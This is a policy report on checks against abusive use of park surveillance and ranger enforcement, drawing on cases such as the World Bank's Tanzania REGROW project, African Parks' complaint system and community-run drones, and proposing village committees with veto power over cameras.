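People who live near a project financed by the World Bank can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank followed its own rules. The panel has no power over rangers, but it reports its findings to the Bank's board.

In June 2023, two people living near Ruaha National Park in Tanzania complained about a $150 million project to improve parks and increase tourism. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel (2024), they said that rangers had used excessive force and seized cattle, and that the government planned to evict whole villages. They asked the panel to keep their names secret because they feared retaliation, according to the panel's *Board Discusses Panel's Investigation Report on Tanzania REGROW Project* (2025).

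The Bank's managers replied in August 2023 that they had found no connection between the project and the alleged killings and other abuses, and that the Bank had followed its policies. In June 2024, they corrected themselves and accepted that the project had made violent confrontations more likely by strengthening the park authority's ability to enforce the law. They couldn't verify many of the reported incidents because the project had no adequate system for recording them.

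This correction also applies to donors of surveillance equipment. The Bank's managers had thought of the project as roads, buildings and help for selected villages, and had paid too little attention to the arrests the same park authority made. A donor that gives an agency cameras "for wildlife" can make the same mistake.

The Bank stopped payments in April 2024, ten months after the first complaint. The World Bank (2025) says it did so because the government had begun preparing to move people out of the park without following the agreed rules. The Bank had also found shortcomings in the project's complaint system. The government asked to cancel the project that November.

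The residents gained an assurance and a reporting system from this. According to the World Bank's *Factsheet on Tanzania's REGROW Project and Next Steps* (2025), the government said it had no intention of resettling people "in the foreseeable future" and that they could carry on with their usual livelihoods. The Bank and the government also set up a system for reporting incidents. But with the project cancelled, the Bank has no further payments to withhold if the government changes its mind.

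The Oakland Institute (2025), a campaign group that advised the two complainants, has since alleged further killings by rangers. It asked how the victims' families could use the reporting system and what would keep them safe if they did.

### When the money stops

Donors can't put much pressure on a park agency by threatening to cut funding that has already ended. The United States dismantled USAID in 2025. Schramski and colleagues count $77 million in grants for conservation in Uganda between January 2020 and June 2025, and they include about $60 million of it in the funding that ended. Most, but not all, of the activities they counted had American funding. The Fish and Wildlife Service also requested no money for 2026 for a fund that had paid for work on African elephants and rhinos, although Congress makes the final decision on the agency's budget.

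Francis Massé, the geographer who studied the service's earlier spending, told Schramski and colleagues that American money had supported police forces and courts, and that parks might now turn to private security companies. Rosaleen Duffy notes that private anti-poaching groups have no common code of practice. If Massé is right, the cuts could lead to unvetted private guards replacing people the State Department had vetted.

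The cuts probably had less effect on purchases of surveillance equipment. In response to an information request, the US Department of the Interior told Oluka and colleagues that Uganda had received $2.7 million between January 2024 and August 2025 for conservation work, including programmes that involved surveillance technology or security contractors. Nearly four fifths of the money paid for specialists in digital evidence. Uganda's government plans to spend about as much as the full $2.7 million of its own money on a helicopter, and no foreign donor can attach conditions to that purchase.

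Other donors still have some influence. The Uganda Wildlife Authority's spokesperson listed France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Italy among its foreign backers.

### Complaints to African Parks

Some governments let a charity run a park, and the charity can then investigate complaints itself. African Parks, the largest such organisation, has about 2,000 rangers and manages parks in 13 countries. Olivier van Beemen, a journalist who wrote a book about it, told Schramski and colleagues that people often see it as "a state within the state", because it takes over law enforcement and the power to detain people. African Parks replied that it works under the laws of sovereign governments.

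African Parks' complaint system dates from 2003. A complaints officer receives each case and a committee reviews it. In 2020, the organization added a part specifically for human rights.

The system has received serious allegations, but its findings have been hard for outsiders to trust. In 2019, a man said rangers had made him drink petrol at Odzala-Kokoua, a national park in the Republic of Congo. African Parks investigated and concluded he had drunk it voluntarily. It also investigated three allegations at the same park, including claims of killings and torture, and told GAO it had found no evidence for them. These conclusions might be correct, but African Parks was judging rangers in a park it ran. Pillay and colleagues note that, under United Nations guidance, organisations should not investigate such complaints against themselves.

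It is also unclear when African Parks told its American funder, the Fish and Wildlife Service, about the investigations. GAO reported that African Parks had informed the service of the three allegations at Odzala-Kokoua. But REDD-Monitor's *US government stops funding to WWF, WCS and other conservation organisations* (2020), a critical blog that quotes a government memo, says African Parks closed three investigations in 2019 with no documented notice to the service until the service asked for information. If these were the same cases, African Parks may have reported them only when asked.

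In June 2022, someone accused a ranger at Odzala-Kokoua of sexual exploitation and abuse. African Parks requires its staff to tell donors about such allegations within 72 hours, but they did not. The State Department, which was funding work in the park, learned of the case from GAO's auditors. The department rated African Parks a "high-risk" recipient and required updates on its safeguards. At Garamba, a park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, African Parks changed its complaint process because of concerns that it was ineffective and hard for residents to use.

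African Parks told Schramski and colleagues that independent, external bodies now take part in its complaint system "at all stages from detection to resolution". To judge this claim, residents would need to know who those bodies are, whether they can publish their findings and whether African Parks must act on them.

### Where people do complain

A complaint system that receives no complaints may be hard to use. WWF's system, launched in January 2016, had received no complaints by the end of 2017, even though WWF staff in several countries had heard allegations of abuse. WWF opened a whistleblower hotline to the public in 2017, but people needed a phone or email to use it, and few people near the parks had heard of it. The lack of formal complaints at Corbett may have a similar explanation.

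An independent human rights centre in Bayanga, Central African Republic, did better. It handled about 40 grievances between April 2016 and December 2019, five of them about rangers. WWF supports the centre, which is a separate organisation. The centre also helps people from marginalised communities get access to justice, and Pillay and colleagues considered it a model for other countries. Forty cases in nearly four years is not many, but a centre like this would at least give a woman whose picture had leaked somewhere to complain other than the forest office.

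### What could the suppliers require?

The makers of data platforms could also set conditions on their use, since parks rely heavily on a few platforms. For example, when the Allen Institute for AI donated EarthRanger to Uganda, it could have limited how the wildlife authority used the platform. Oluka and colleagues don't mention any such limits.

The maker of a surveillance tool could forbid customers to give an army pictures of people, require a log of who opens those pictures, and switch off alerts about people unless a manager gives a written reason. Default settings may matter more than the contract, because a busy agency will often leave them unchanged. The developers of SERCA, the planned merger of SMART and EarthRanger, have a good opportunity to set such defaults for well over a thousand sites at once.

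Enforcing a contract would be harder. A maker can close an agency's account if the software runs on the maker's servers, but it can do little after delivery if the software runs on the park's computer. Closing an account would also cut off rangers who use the map to call for help and villages that get warnings about elephants. An agency could reasonably doubt that the maker would close its account, and a government with enough money could buy another system.

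### Asking the village first

Residents have the most direct interest in where the cameras go. The usual standard for seeking Indigenous peoples' agreement is free, prior and informed consent, which means they agree without pressure, before the work begins, and knowing what it involves.

A mapping project in Batang Lupar, a remote district of Indonesian Borneo, shows how villagers can help oversee the use of drones. *Drones, communities and nature* (Sauls, Paneque-Gálvez and colleagues, 2023) includes it as one of six cases. Villagers had said they wanted detailed maps for negotiating with companies and the government. Researchers explained the aims and methods at several village meetings, and the village assembly consented before the flights began. "Village experts" chosen by the community helped identify the land in the pictures. The researchers then met groups of villagers separately by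 gender and age to ask what else belonged on the map, and displayed the result publicly so anyone could suggest changes.

At Messok Dja, a forest in the Republic of Congo, WWF sought residents' consent much too late. The government had recognised the area as a possible park in 2011, but WWF did not start talking to the affected communities until 2017, by which time they were responding to a plan other people had made. Pillay and colleagues found that local staff had made a creative effort but had misunderstood basic parts of the consent process, so the process did not meet international standards.

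Consent was also easier to get at Batang Lupar than it would be in a tiger reserve, because the villagers wanted the maps and expected to use them. A park agency that asks to put cameras on the paths where people gather firewood is offering those people much less, so it has to be prepared for them to refuse.

### A committee that can say no

An agreement at the start doesn't help if staff later move a camera or start using its pictures for fines. A standing village committee could deal with this if it could refuse new devices and order existing ones removed. It would need a list of the devices near the village, a summary of how staff had used pictures of people, and a deadline for the agency to carry out the committee's decisions.

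There seems to be no published case of a park agency giving a village committee this power over cameras or drones. The nearest example is the council-run forest near Corbett's northern boundary, where residents had agreed to the cameras, but it isn't clear whether the council could have had them removed.

Agencies would object that a committee member might be a poacher, or related to one. This is a serious risk where a single rhino horn is worth more than most villagers earn. To reduce it, the committee could set rules for areas, such as "no cameras along the stream below the village", without learning exactly where the other cameras are. Its veto could apply in the buffer zone and around villages but not in an uninhabited core. For a suspected serious crime, the agency could ask a magistrate to approve a hidden camera for a fixed number of days.

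The harder problem is who sits on the committee. At Corbett, women suffered most from the cameras, which some of their male relatives approved of. If men like these controlled the committee, they could vote to keep every camera and then say the village had consented.

Caste could distort the result in the same way, as it did when Corbett's drone team chose which villages to ask. A committee that covered several villages might protect only the most powerful one. Local bodies already manage Chitwan's buffer zone, and Pillay and colleagues urged WWF to press for an end to the exclusion of marginalised groups from them.

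Reserving a few seats for women may not be enough, because a woman might not speak freely in front of her father-in-law. A safer rule would let a separate women's meeting veto any camera site, even if the main committee had approved it. The women's union that invited Simlai to speak draws its members from the villages around Corbett and could organise such meetings. Dalit and herder communities would also need a veto over sites near their homes. The agency would lose some good camera positions. Nobody seems to have tested whether women would feel able to use the veto.

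### Communities with their own drones

Residents can run some equipment themselves instead of only approving the agency's. Communities' control varies a lot across the six cases that Sauls and colleagues describe.

| Place | Who controls the drones and data | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Petén, Guatemala | Community organisations own and fly the drones and analyse the data | Purchase and training have relied on donors |
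| Loreto and Ucayali, Peru | Indigenous communities own and fly the drones and report what they find | Reliance on donors; the state rarely has the means to act |
| Michoacán, Mexico | Residents fly a university's drones and help analyse the data | Permits, and a duty to give mapping data to the government |
| Batang Lupar, Indonesia | Partners provide the drones; villagers check and use the maps | The state mapping body has not recognised the maps |
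| Kembayan, Indonesia | Partners provide the drones; villagers help with the analysis | Land disputes with palm oil companies |
| Guaviare, Colombia | A state research institute flies the drones; farmers' groups seek to use the results | Armed groups have banned drones |

The communities in Guatemala gained the most. They hold concessions, which are long-term rights to use the forest, and used drones to detect fires and illegal clearing. They publicised this work when the concessions were due for renewal, and won another 25 years. The drones weren't the only reason, since forests under these concessions already had less deforestation and fewer fires than state-managed land.

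Residents near the La Mintzita springs in Mexico used drones to document pollution and illegal building, but the rules require them to give their mapping data to government agencies. The agencies can use the data after 12 to 18 months, possibly for projects that residents oppose. The community also depends on when a university team is available.

Sauls and colleagues drew these cases from places where they had worked, often in support of the communities, so the cases may leave out failed projects. More importantly, none of the six communities used its drones to check how a park agency watched people. They were mostly trying to keep out companies and illegal loggers or to secure their land.

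Community drones can also harm neighbours. In Peru, Indigenous monitors visit and investigate places where satellites have detected clearing, and pass some cases to the authorities. Whoever cleared the land may be an outsider with a chainsaw or a poor family from the next village. Monitors would need much the same rules on pictures and reporting as rangers do. *Grounding drones in political ecology* (Bersaglio, 2023) suggests asking who owns a drone, who pays for it, who controls the data and who decides how to use them, which are good questions about a village's drone as well as a park's.

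Van Gujjar herders in India are making maps with drones and satellite images to support their claims under the Forest Rights Act. Simlai told Mongabay India that they used to draw these maps by hand and switched for greater accuracy. If the claims were recognised, officials could no longer treat the herders as trespassers, which would put them in a much stronger position to object to a camera. But the Batang Lupar case suggests that accuracy may not be enough. The new maps there met the government's objection that sketch maps were too informal, but its mapping agency still hadn't accepted them.

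### Comparing the checks

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above. "Cost" means the cost to the park agency.

| Check | Cost | Independence | Power to stop a deployment | If the funder left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's conditions | Low: regular reports | Fairly high, but the donor wants its project to succeed | Can withhold money for new equipment | Ends |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Low, because the Bank pays | High | None directly; the Bank can suspend payments | Mostly ends |
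| Manager's own complaint system | Moderate: staff and investigators | Low unless outsiders decide cases | Full, if the manager chooses to act | Depends on the manager's budget |
| Separate rights centre | Low, if someone else pays | High | None, but it can help people go to court | Needs another source of money |
| Platform maker | Low | Fairly high | Can close an account it hosts | Continues while the maker provides the service |
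| Village committee with a veto | Low: meetings and moved cameras | High, if residents choose the members | Full, within its area | Continues |
| Community-run drones | Low for the agency, high for residents | High | None | Hard to maintain |

The donors and the World Bank controlled funding, but they used that power months or years after the first allegations, usually after journalists or campaigners had publicised them. A committee could act within days because its members would see the camera as they walked past. But it would be much worse at investigating a killing or getting records from an army, so residents would still need a rights centre, a lawyer or a court for the most serious cases.

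If a foreign funder left, a village committee would be the cheapest of these checks to keep going. The committee and the women's meeting each need a place to meet and perhaps some pay for members' time. The committee's veto would probably lapse with the grant if it was written into the grant agreement, but it would still bind the next park director if it was in the park's official rules or in national law.
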